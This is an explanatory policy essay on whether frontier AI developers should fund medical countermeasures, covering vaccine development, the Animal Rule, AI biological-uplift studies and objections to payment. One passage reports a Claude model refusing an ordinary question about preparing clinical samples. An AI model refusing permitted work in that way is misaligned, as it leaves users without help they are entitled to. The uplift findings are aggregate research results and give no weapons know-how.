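# Funding medical countermeasures with money from frontier AI companies

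## What medical countermeasures are and why the market undersupplies them

A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, drug, antibody or diagnostic test for use against a biological, chemical or similar threat. Examples include anthrax vaccines, nerve gas antidotes and Ebola tests. Governments have long been the main customers for such products, and often the only ones. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them), say that their models may help people cause biological harm. Since 2025, some have begun to pay for defences through investments in start-ups, foundation grants and computing credits.

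The worry behind these payments has some experimental support. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper from a US policy panel, cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote markedly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model to help them. The increase in what a person can do with an AI model, compared with what they could do without it, is usually called uplift. What the companies' money can buy depends on how countermeasures are developed and why private firms make so few without intervention.

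### What counts as a countermeasure

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical products for the American market, defines medical countermeasures broadly. Its *What are Medical Countermeasures?* lists gloves, respirators and ventilators along with vaccines, drugs and tests. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, gives a shorter list: biologics such as vaccines and antibodies, drugs, and devices such as diagnostic tests. The shorter list is better for counting money because protective equipment avoids most of the difficulties that hold vaccines back. Hospitals and factories buy masks and gloves all year, and gloves don't need a three-phase human trial.

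Medical countermeasures are only one part of biodefence. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also wants investment in disease surveillance, forensic tools that trace where a microbe came from, testing of AI models before release, and DNA-synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom DNA against records of dangerous sequences. These may all lower the risk, but they don't protect, treat or diagnose a patient. When a company announces money for "biodefence", it could therefore mean a grant for screening software or for a vaccine trial, and only the trial grant pays for a countermeasure. A diagnostic test run on a sick person counts as a countermeasure, while a programme that looks for viruses in sewage is surveillance, even if the two use the same machines.

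### One vaccine from design to delivery

Anthrax vaccines illustrate the whole process of developing a countermeasure. The US government began trying to buy a better one soon after the anthrax letters of 2001. The work starts in a laboratory, where researchers choose a piece of the microbe that can train the immune system without causing disease. They then test whether the candidate vaccine protects animals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, usually pays for this early work.

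Human trials come next. Phase 1 mostly tests safety, typically in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 tests dose and immune response in hundreds of people, and phase 3, usually with thousands, tests whether vaccinated people fall ill less often. The manufacturer of an ordinary vaccine pays for these trials because it expects to recover the cost through sales. For a countermeasure, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a US federal agency, usually pays. According to a 2011 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, NIH funds early research, BARDA funds advanced development, and a fund called Project BioShield pays for purchases.

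If the trials succeed, the FDA can license the vaccine. It can also authorise emergency use of an unapproved product after a senior official makes a formal finding. For example, the Secretary of Homeland Security can determine that a domestic emergency exists or could well arise (Congressional Research Service, *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA's Related Authorities*, 2018).

The manufacturer then has to turn a laboratory procedure into millions of identical doses, and recovers the cost through the price. The US government has also paid for factory capacity in advance, though GAO found in 2023 that the sites were used too little before COVID-19 to develop that capacity fully. Finished doses go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medicines. Doses expire and have to be replaced, so the stockpile is a recurring expense. GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007),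 for example, warned that stocks of the existing anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, would start to expire in 2008. Health workers deliver the doses under federal, state and local plans. Internationally, Gavi, an alliance that makes vaccines available to countries that need them, handles some of the last steps. Gavi's *Preparing for AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2026) describes the alliance as a custodian of emergency stockpiles and a source of rapid funding in outbreaks.

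The better anthrax vaccine stalled partway along this route. *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (Kadlec 2013), a brief for a Washington think tank, describes how VaxGen, a small Californian company that had never licensed a vaccine, won the first BioShield contract in 2004. The contract was worth $877.5 million for 75 million doses, with the first 25 million due within two years. VaxGen missed its milestones, and in December 2006 the Department of Health and Human Services ended the contract, having paid $1.5 million. GAO investigators found that the department had signed while the vaccine was still at an early stage, with serious manufacturing problems unsolved, and that VaxGen lacked expertise and had few other sources of money. They also found that nobody knew at the signing what tests the FDA would require for emergency use, so much of the company's expensive testing produced data that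 did not answer the FDA's questions.

People in the industry call the stretch between a promising candidate and a licence the "valley of death". Costs rise steeply there and most candidates fail. GAO testimony from 2011 put the failure rate for most drugs, vaccines and diagnostic devices at more than 80 percent, depending on the stage from which failures are counted. A large drug company can spread that risk over many products, but a small company may have only one.

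The pattern has continued since VaxGen. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) tracks products against thirteen dangerous viruses. The Secretariat found that, excluding COVID-19 and two newly added viruses, the clinical pipeline had shrunk and the vast majority of active candidates were in phase 1. Only one, a children's mpox vaccine, moved from phase 2 to phase 3. Late trials depend on an ongoing outbreak, and one Ebola drug trial stopped because the disease was fading. For Hantaan virus, which spreads to people from rodents, the Secretariat found seven vaccines and three treatments at the preclinical stage and none in active clinical development.

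### The Animal Rule

Nobody can run an ordinary phase 3 trial of an anthrax vaccine. Inhalational anthrax is too rare for researchers to vaccinate thousands of people and count who falls ill, and exposing volunteers on purpose would be unethical. In 2002 the FDA therefore issued regulations, commonly known as the Animal Rule, under which it may accept animal studies as proof that a product works, if the results make a benefit in humans reasonably likely. The FDA's *Animal Rule Information* sets four conditions:

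- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent does its damage and how the product prevents it.
- The effect appears in more than one animal species expected to respond as humans do, or in a single species that scientists have characterised well enough to rely on.
- The outcome that researchers measure in the animals relates clearly to the benefit wanted in people, which generally means survival.
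- Data on how the product behaves in the body allow researchers to choose an effective human dose.

The rule changes only how the maker proves efficacy, so the maker must still show in people that the product is safe. It must also study the product in real use if an emergency makes that feasible and ethical, and tell patients that the evidence of benefit comes only from animals. The FDA applies the rule only when no other path to approval is available.

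The FDA's *CDER Drug and Biologic Animal Rule Approvals* lists eighteen approvals between February 2003 and October 2024, fewer than one a year. At least eight were new uses for products already on the market, including three common antibiotics for plague and, for radiation sickness, four drugs that raise blood-cell counts. Two of the eighteen were for anthrax vaccines. BioThrax was approved for use after exposure in 2015, and Cyfendus, a version with an added immune booster, was approved in 2023, almost nineteen years after VaxGen signed its contract.

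The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found no new use of the rule in its latest year of review, and named the lack of standard animal models for epidemic diseases as an obstacle. A funder could pay for such a model directly. The work is dull and yields no product, but developers can use the model to test every later candidate against the same disease.

### Why companies stay away

The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* reports that industry representatives blamed the shortage of countermeasures after 2001 on the lack of a significant commercial market. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI, 2025), an international partnership that funds vaccine development, gives a similar explanation for the shortage of vaccines against emerging diseases and calls it a market failure.

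The most obvious problem is that demand may never come. Suppose a company's vaccine candidate has a one-in-six chance of getting through human trials, the rate Kadlec gives for the fifty largest drug firms. If there is also a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure) that anybody will want the vaccine before it expires, the chance of a sale is one in sixty. A sale would then have to bring in sixty times the outlay for the company to break even on average. The true multiple would be lower, since many candidates fail early, before much money is spent, but few boards would approve a project that needed even thirty times its outlay. The company could use the same laboratory to work on diabetes instead. Ascletis, the developer of an mpox drug, recently closed its antiviral programmes to concentrate on metabolic disease, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat.

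A stockpile purchase removes some of this uncertainty but creates another kind, because the buyer is usually one government. According to Kadlec, a company then has to guess how much the government will buy, whether Congress will vote the money, how regulators will judge a product that has only animal evidence, and who will pay if the product injures someone. The government can also push the price down once the company has spent its money on a product that nobody else wants. A careful company will foresee this and not start development.

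A vaccine that stops an outbreak early also protects people who neither took it nor paid for it, including people in other countries. Economists call such things public goods, and each potential payer has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Gavi's chief executive calls the whole system of vaccine development, stockpiles and emergency finance a public good, and argues that investment against unlikely but very severe threats will stay too small without special incentives.

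Companies do fund research when an outbreak creates customers. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat found that industry had overtaken the US government as the largest research funder for mpox and H5N1 bird flu, both of which were spreading. But it also found that industry funding had historically risen and fallen with outbreaks. In the 2024 financial year, H5N1 research received about $50 million from all sources, compared with $1.5 billion for COVID-19. The H5N1 figure is about what the world spent on earlier coronaviruses before the COVID-19 pandemic.

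### Push and pull funding

One of the two basic ways funders can fill the gap is push funding, which pays for research and development in advance, so the funder loses the money if no product results. In the Pandemic Antiviral Discovery initiative, for example, the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy pooled money for early work on antiviral drugs.

Pull funding is money promised for a result, such as a guaranteed purchase or a prize. For example, Bavarian Nordic received a priority review voucher when the FDA approved its chikungunya vaccine in 2025, and would not have received it if the vaccine had failed. The holder of a voucher can use it to get a faster FDA review of another product, or sell it.

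VaxGen's contract was pull funding on a larger scale. The government promised to pay about $11.70 a dose on delivery, so when no doses arrived it lost very little money, but it also had no vaccine. Kadlec notes that BioShield removed the developer's market risk but not its technical risk. A small company that investors doubt can't pay for a trial this year with a promise of $877.5 million in the future. Congress created BARDA in 2006 largely to fill that gap with push funding. The drawback of push funding is that the funder has to pick candidates before anyone knows which ones work, so it also pays for some that fail.

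### Preparing before the threat has a name

All of this assumes that the disease is known in advance, which is not the case for a new virus, natural or engineered. Planners call the unknown pathogen "Disease X" and prepare for it by doing whatever work does not depend on its identity.

Developers can prepare for new diseases with platform technologies and prototype vaccines. A platform is a standard way of building a product. The backbone, manufacturing process and quality tests stay the same, and developers change only the part specific to the disease. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 are a familiar example. Prototype vaccines are useful because viruses in the same family resemble one another. A team can take a vaccine against one member through early trials, learn which viral component makes a good target and what dose works, and adapt the design when a relative appears. CEPI's *The Global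 Pandemic Preparedness Summit* describes a library of such prototypes for the 25 families of viruses known to infect humans.

The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 and G20 governments have endorsed, aims to have three products ready within 100 days of the recognition of a pandemic threat: an accurate rapid test approved for immediate use, a first treatment with emergency authorisation, and a vaccine with emergency authorisation that is ready for production at scale. CEPI's *What will it take?* (2022) reports that the first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the release of the virus's genetic sequence, and the previous record was nearly five years. A vaccine in 100 days would have arrived in April 2020, when the world had recorded just over 2 million cases, rather than in December, when the total was almost 70 million.

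CEPI names five pieces of work that have to come first:

1. a library of prototype vaccines across virus families;
2. clinical trial networks with procedures agreed beforehand;
3. faster ways to find markers in the blood that give an early sign of whether a vaccine works;
4. factories around the world that can switch to a new vaccine quickly;
5. disease surveillance that raises the alarm early.

When an outbreak started, scientists would sequence the virus, take the nearest prototype from the library, replace its disease-specific part and make doses for a short trial. Steps normally done one after another would be done at the same time. Devex, a news outlet on international development, reports that regulators might then allow the vaccine for people at high risk while larger trials continued.

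The 100-day target leaves out some of the time at the start and end of a response. *From pandemic to preparedness* (Lucera, 2026), an interview with CEPI's director of strategy, notes that the 100 days begin only once somebody has detected and characterised the threat. They end when a vaccine is ready for mass production, which is well before the population has been vaccinated. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat says the target is not yet achievable in many areas.

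The prototype library also has the worst market of anything described so far, because a prototype against a virus that has not appeared has no customers. A promise to buy finished doses therefore doesn't help, and a funder has to pay for the work itself or for milestones along the way.

### What AI can and cannot speed up

AI helps most at the beginning of the pipeline. Cherian and Hebbeler's *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* describes CEPI's existing support for software that ranks virus families by the danger they pose, a search for immune targets on Nipah and Lassa viruses, and computer design of the vaccine component that provokes the immune response. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat adds antibody design and the screening of existing drugs for new uses. It also cites the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's VaxSeer, whose choice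 of influenza strains for the yearly vaccine beat the World Health Organization's in nine of ten seasons. That result is impressive, but the task is narrow because VaxSeer chooses among known strains for a vaccine that factories already make every year.

The Secretariat also claims that AI is cutting development times from years to months. Its own survey of stalled candidates shows little sign of that yet, and it acknowledges that laboratories must check computer predictions. AI may also help design trials and tune manufacturing later in the pipeline, but much of the time those stages take depends on biological processes. According to CEPI, a full immune response traditionally takes 14 to 21 days to observe. The PDA Letter, a pharmaceutical manufacturing magazine, mentions unpublished Oxford proposals that could cut manufacturing time on one widely used vaccine platform to 45 days. If those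 two steps ran one after the other, they would take 59 to 66 of the 100 days, even if design took no time. CEPI is therefore interested in earlier immune markers and faster manufacturing.

The value of a better design tool therefore depends on the product. Several of the priority viruses already have vaccine candidates in phase 1 waiting for trial funding, and a new one would have to wait too. Treatments are scarcer. The Secretariat found ten vaccines against H5N1 in human trials but no drugs or antibodies, so a good new treatment candidate would fill a gap if somebody paid to test it.

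## Deciding whether AI developers should pay

Frontier AI developers have begun to pay for countermeasures, but nobody has settled whether they owe the money or are donating it. Developers could usually choose what a donation supports, but not how money they owe is used. People who want developers to pay rely on four arguments, which would justify different amounts and kinds of payment.

### Four arguments for payment

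Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever creates a risk or harm should bear the cost of preventing or repairing it. The members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted it for environmental policy in 1972, and governments at the Rio Earth Summit endorsed it in 1992. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

- Whoever creates a risk should pay to prevent or repair the harm.
- Frontier developers add to the risk of a biological attack.
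- Countermeasures reduce the harm from such an attack.
- Developers should therefore help to pay for countermeasures.

Under the OECD's version of the polluter-pays principle, public authorities decide what needs doing and the polluter bears the cost, so a factory that has to pay for cleaning a river doesn't choose which river to clean.

A second argument concerns behaviour and not fairness. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) that a business will do too much of something that harms outsiders unless a tax makes it bear the cost. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Steven Shavell, an economist who studies law, showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a party who pays for all the harm it causes has reason both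 to take care and to do less of the risky activity, while a party who pays only when careless has little reason to do less. For AI developers, these ideas combine as follows:

- A company takes too little care, and releases too much, when other people bear the cost of the harm.
- The developer can reduce the risk from its own model more cheaply than anyone else can, through safeguards, restricted access or delay.
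- A charge that rises and falls with the risk gives the developer a reason to do so.
- Developers should therefore pay in proportion to the risk they create.

Suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack costing society $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, and safeguards costing $3 million a year would halve it. A developer that pays nothing for the harm saves $3 million by skipping the safeguards. If it has to pay for the expected harm, it will buy them, because its total cost falls from $10 million to $8 million. But if it owes a vaccine fund a flat $10 million whatever it does, the safeguards raise its total cost to $13 million, so it skips them. A flat contribution may therefore satisfy the polluter-pays principle without improving the developer's incentives.

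Another difficulty, which Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), is that the threat of paying damages deters a company much less when the damages would exceed everything it owns. Damages from a pandemic could easily be that large, so there is a case for collecting money in advance as well as suing afterwards.

The third argument starts from profit:

- Those who profit from an activity that endangers others should share the cost of protecting them.
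- Frontier developers profit from models with biological capabilities, and they can afford to contribute.
- They should therefore contribute.

The case for making AI developers pay depends more on the link between their profit and the risk than on their ability to pay, since a bank could afford it too. Dawn Bloxwich, who leads a team that investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, told the Financial Times in 2026 that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. AI companies sell that information. OpenAI's customers for its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, include Amgen and Moderna, according to Infobae's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). But drug companies and their patients also benefit from the models, so this argument supports making developers pay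 only part of the bill. It applies only weakly to a developer that gives its model away at a loss.

The fourth argument is about timing:

- Defences with long lead times are worth more if work on them starts early.
- Developers see new capabilities before anybody else does, and they can spend money faster than legislatures can.
- Developers should therefore pay now, at least until governments act.

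OpenAI executives said in June 2025 that they expected coming models to reach the company's high-risk classification for biological weapons soon (Fortune, 2025). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked the US government to make DNA-synthesis screening compulsory, but Congress had not done so as of November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times overview *Silicon meets DNA*.

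However, developers are not the first to see every threat. Hersman and Nelson (2026) observe in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an essay in Time, that companies hold data on what their models can do and on suspicious users, while governments hold the classified intelligence about states and terrorist groups. A developer may know that its new model is better at virology but not which pathogen a hostile group is working on, and therefore not which vaccine is most urgent.

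### What the uplift studies have found

All four arguments rely to some extent on the claim that AI models make a biological attack more likely, and the polluter-pays argument fails without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct test, a randomised trial run in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and included o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and, from partway through the trial, GPT-5. They ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous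 requests.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells. There, 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from 0.74, which would mean that AI help made success less likely, to 2.62.

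So few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but with the rates they saw, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design.

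The weak result has two competing explanations. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. The other is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records for one of the tasks. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The re-examination found that only 29 had used the right materials with a workable method, which makes the success rate 12 out of 29, or 41%. Those 29 may simply have been the more able participants, so the higher rate doesn't show that everyone else would have managed the practical work. But wrong advice clearly explains part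 of the failure, and the paper reports that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Studies of work done on a computer find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The models were again mostly from the first half of 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude Opus 4 added midway), so newer models can't explain why the effect was larger than in the laboratory trial.

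But a large multiple can start from a low base. On one virology test in the study, novices with AI help scored 28%, according to the Hindustan Times report *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026). Experts had averaged 22%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn against comparing uplift figures across such different studies. They conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital work. Two earlier studies in their review, including OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants, found no significant uplift.

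### What developers report about their newest models

Developers have also tested later models themselves, though they choose most of the tests. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organisations. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) as GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that OpenAI rated the model's biological and chemical capability as High, one level below the top rating of Critical. The model passed the High threshold in three of four evaluations, after an adjustment for questions it refused to answer.

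In November, OpenAI published a system card, its report on safety testing, for GPT-6.2. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two pandemic scientists who tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could come up with new biological threats and found it weak at combining known ideas into new ones. OpenAI also commissioned a test of how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could do alone, but has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

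Anthropic's findings vary with the model. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for the spring 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with the model's help. People using Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 critical errors. In June, Anthropic said, with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons. In August, it said that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Anthropic treats several of its models, including the later Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop new ones.

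Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Reflection, another AI developer, asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus using either its Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anybody can download. It concluded that neither model gave material help. The trial was small, one participant's unusual score distorted the results, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

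No published randomised trial has tested the models of late 2026 on physical laboratory work. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the Financial Times that researchers can't test the whole process because they can't have someone build a bioweapon. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the same newspaper that scientists had not agreed on the level of risk.

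Even an exact measure of uplift would not be enough to calculate the added risk, which also depends on how many people try to cause harm, who they are and how much damage they could do. Chan and colleagues suggest that lone actors gain mostly information and troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine that help with skills and equipment they already have. Trained people may matter more than the novices in the trials. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026) counts five such cases in *Anthropic report* and notes that Anthropic acted voluntarily.

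The claim that AI models add to the risk is therefore plausible but unmeasured. That is enough to justify a precautionary contribution, much as a factory owner pays for sprinklers without proof that there will be a fire. A developer that tells regulators its model may help people make weapons would also struggle to deny that it adds any risk. But nobody can yet use these studies to calculate how much a company should pay, and a charge gives companies an incentive to reduce the risk only if it follows that risk fairly closely.

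### Objections to payment

One objection is that outbreaks are hard to attribute to AI companies. Most outbreaks are natural, and a vaccine against a natural disease protects people from something no AI company caused. Even after a deliberate attack, investigators might not be able to tell which model the attacker used or whether it made any difference.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make this harder. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026), by a microbiology researcher, describes a small comparison in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused an ordinary question about preparing clinical samples, while all the open-weight models answered it. An expert gave the best two of those answers 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. This was one harmless question, but it illustrates how easily a user can switch models. Specialised biology software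 is also widely available. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. The researchers examined 57 of the most advanced tools and found that 61.5% of those they considered potentially dangerous were fully open source.

Reflection judged Beam by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it added beyond that of models already available. This is a sensible way to decide whether to release one model, but it can make every company's contribution look like zero. If three companies offer models that give an attacker exactly the same help, each can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, even though withdrawing all three would remove the help entirely.

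The usual reply is to charge developers as a group and divide the bill by a rough measure, such as sales or computing power. Courts have accepted a similar solution when many firms made the same harmful drug and nobody could identify the maker of a particular dose. Natural outbreaks are a reason to reduce the developers' share, but not to zero. It is harder to charge developers abroad and academic groups that release tools for free. If a levy misses them, the companies that pay must cover risks that others create, and some users may switch to models whose makers pay nothing.

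Critics also fear that developers will treat payment as permission to release. The classic evidence is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for twenty weeks. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels. Lateness at those six centres rose over the following weeks and settled at roughly twice its earlier level, while there was no such change at the four centres without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, lateness did not come down again.

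Many readers conclude that the fine turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered that parents may have learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen to them. Either process could affect an AI company. A large donation to vaccine research may make directors less uneasy about a release, and officials who have come to rely on the donations may be slower to object. The Haifa result also suggests that a company might not regain its old caution if the payments stopped.

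The comparison is limited because parents were making small personal choices, whereas a developer's release decisions involve lawyers, regulators and written safety policies. The fine was also tiny, although Pigou would have expected a low fine to leave too much lateness, not to increase it. In his scheme, a company that pays the full cost of its harm may go ahead, so the charge is meant to act as permission. This works tolerably well for smoke, where officials can estimate the damage and compensate the neighbours, but badly for a pandemic, because nobody can estimate the cost well and money can't compensate the dead. The safest response is to decide whether to allow a release without considering whether the developer pays.

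There is no good evidence yet that a developer has released a model because it had paid for defences, but company statements sometimes connect funding defences with releasing models. Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026 with support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs, said the combined effort would "contribute to the safe deployment of AI" (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Bloomberg). His claim may well be correct, but it would become a problem if a developer cited the lab's future vaccines as a reason to weaken its safeguards today.

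Another objection is that treating people after an attack is a poor substitute for preventing it. Even if a vaccine met the 100-day target, a fast-spreading virus would have more than three months to spread before the vaccine was ready. Blocking a request or refusing a DNA order protects everyone, including people whom a vaccine would reach too late. These measures also don't require anyone to guess the pathogen in advance. If a developer can't afford both prevention and treatment, prevention looks like the better purchase.

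Prevention can also fail. Sella Nevo's team at RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop every attempt, and recommends several layers: restrictions on access, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Guerra makes a similar case in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. Some biosecurity researchers also think people rely too much on laboratory work being difficult. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills. If they are right, attackers will sometimes get past the earlier layers, and only the last one will help the people who fall ill. Countermeasures are also useful against natural disease, so the money wouldn't be wasted even if AI never contributed to an attack.

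The last objection is that private donors would set public priorities. A company might prefer to fund vaccines designed with its own model over a dull animal study that every manufacturer could use. It might also prefer to fund work on threats that make its technology look powerful. Hersman and Nelson complain that the AI safety field already concentrates on the lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and neglects chemical weapons, agents that don't spread between people, and attacks by states. Company funding could bias countermeasure research in the same way. A company could instead pay and let others choose what to fund. This answers the objection only if the company really gives up the choice, and donors can influence research in less obvious ways too.

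### Resilience as a part of safety

OpenAI has made the most developed case for paying. Sam Altman, its chief executive, argues that no company alone can contain threats such as new pathogens, and that society as a whole has to prepare for them. In its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, the company calls on societies to build resilience faster than AI raises the risk.

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme at the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, compares AI with fire and electricity in *Resilience in the age of AI*. Both caused terrible accidents, and people made them safer by adding layers of protection: fire brigades, hydrants and building codes for fire, and insulated wires, circuit breakers and independent testing for electricity. He writes that the early OpenAI team thought safety depended mainly on alignment, the technical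 problem of making a model follow human intentions. He still considers alignment critical but now calls it "only one part of the puzzle". He adds that resilience to fire took millennia to build and resilience to electricity took decades, but people may have only years to build it for AI.

The argument is sound but limited. One company's perfectly aligned model doesn't stop an attacker from using another company's badly guarded one, while better vaccines would help whichever model the attacker used. The argument also gives a company a reason to pay for countermeasures without admitting fault, which may be part of its appeal.

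Critics see the focus on resilience as shifting responsibility away from AI developers. Heath (2026), who interviewed Zaremba for *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, remarked that the word "resilience" implies that AI's advance is inevitable and something to withstand. Zaremba told him, "There is no way to align fire." But unlike fire, an AI model is made by a company that decides when to train it, what it will refuse and who may use it. If society has to adapt to whatever developers release, hospitals, health agencies and taxpayers take on costs that a different release decision might have avoided, even though they had no vote on the release.

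Zaremba's own examples partly support the critics. Electrical safety came from codes and testing bodies that put demands on manufacturers and installers, as well as from hospitals that got better at treating burns. Read this way, resilience includes strict duties for developers, and Zaremba does list model safety among the foundation's four priorities. The disagreement is over what happens when those duties compete with funding for countermeasures. Paying for vaccines adds protection if a developer also strengthens its safeguards, but paying for them while relaxing safeguards shifts the burden to everyone else. Outsiders can tell which is happening only if they can see both the spending and the safeguards.

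### Paying, paying for countermeasures, and controlling the money

Discussions of company funding often merge three claims that need separate support: that developers should pay something, that they should pay for countermeasures in particular, and that they should control the spending.

The case for making AI developers pay something is fairly good. It rests on the polluter-pays principle and the idea that those who profit from a risk should help pay for it, and it requires evidence only that the models may add to the danger. Uncertainty about the risk affects how much developers should pay much more than whether they should pay. It is also a reason to let officials revise the payments as better trials appear, since the main laboratory trial used models more than a year old.

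The claim that the money should go to countermeasures needs further support. Pigou's charge would improve a developer's behaviour even if the government spent the revenue on roads. The polluter-pays principle requires spending that reduces the harm, but DNA screening or better masks might reduce it more for the same money. Zaremba himself gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen, and lists countermeasures alongside protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. The specific reasons to choose countermeasures are their long lead times and the lack of a market for them. These reasons are strongest for work such as prototype vaccines and shared animal models, and weakest for products that a government is already buying.

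Letting developers choose the projects has the least support. They know things that a funder needs, such as which biological tasks their next model will probably be able to do, but they can share this as advisers. Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab shows one way to divide these roles. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments, and Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the lab will be an independent nonprofit. But the support from OpenAI and Anthropic consists of credits for their own models and computing services, so although the lab can choose its research questions, it can't use those credits to pay for a clinical trial.

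## What governments already fund and where it falls short

Governments pay for most countermeasure trials and nearly all stockpiles, so company money will usually add to a public programme or fill a gap between programmes. The United States spends the most and has separate budgets for research, development, purchase and storage.

### How US money moves from laboratory to stockpile

Congress gave four US health agencies $6.7 billion for countermeasures and related work in the financial year ending September 2025, according to ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). ASPR, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, is the part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that runs BARDA, Project BioShield and the Strategic National Stockpile. About $2.85 billion of the $6.7 billion went to NIH for research ranging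 from basic biology to clinical trials.

The $6.7 billion excludes spending by the Defense Department, which runs its own research and passes some candidates on to BARDA, including products against filoviruses, the family that contains the Ebola and Marburg viruses. The department and BARDA also share products. BARDA is working towards approval of the anthrax vaccine Cyfendus for use before exposure, which would give the armed forces another option for vaccinating troops.

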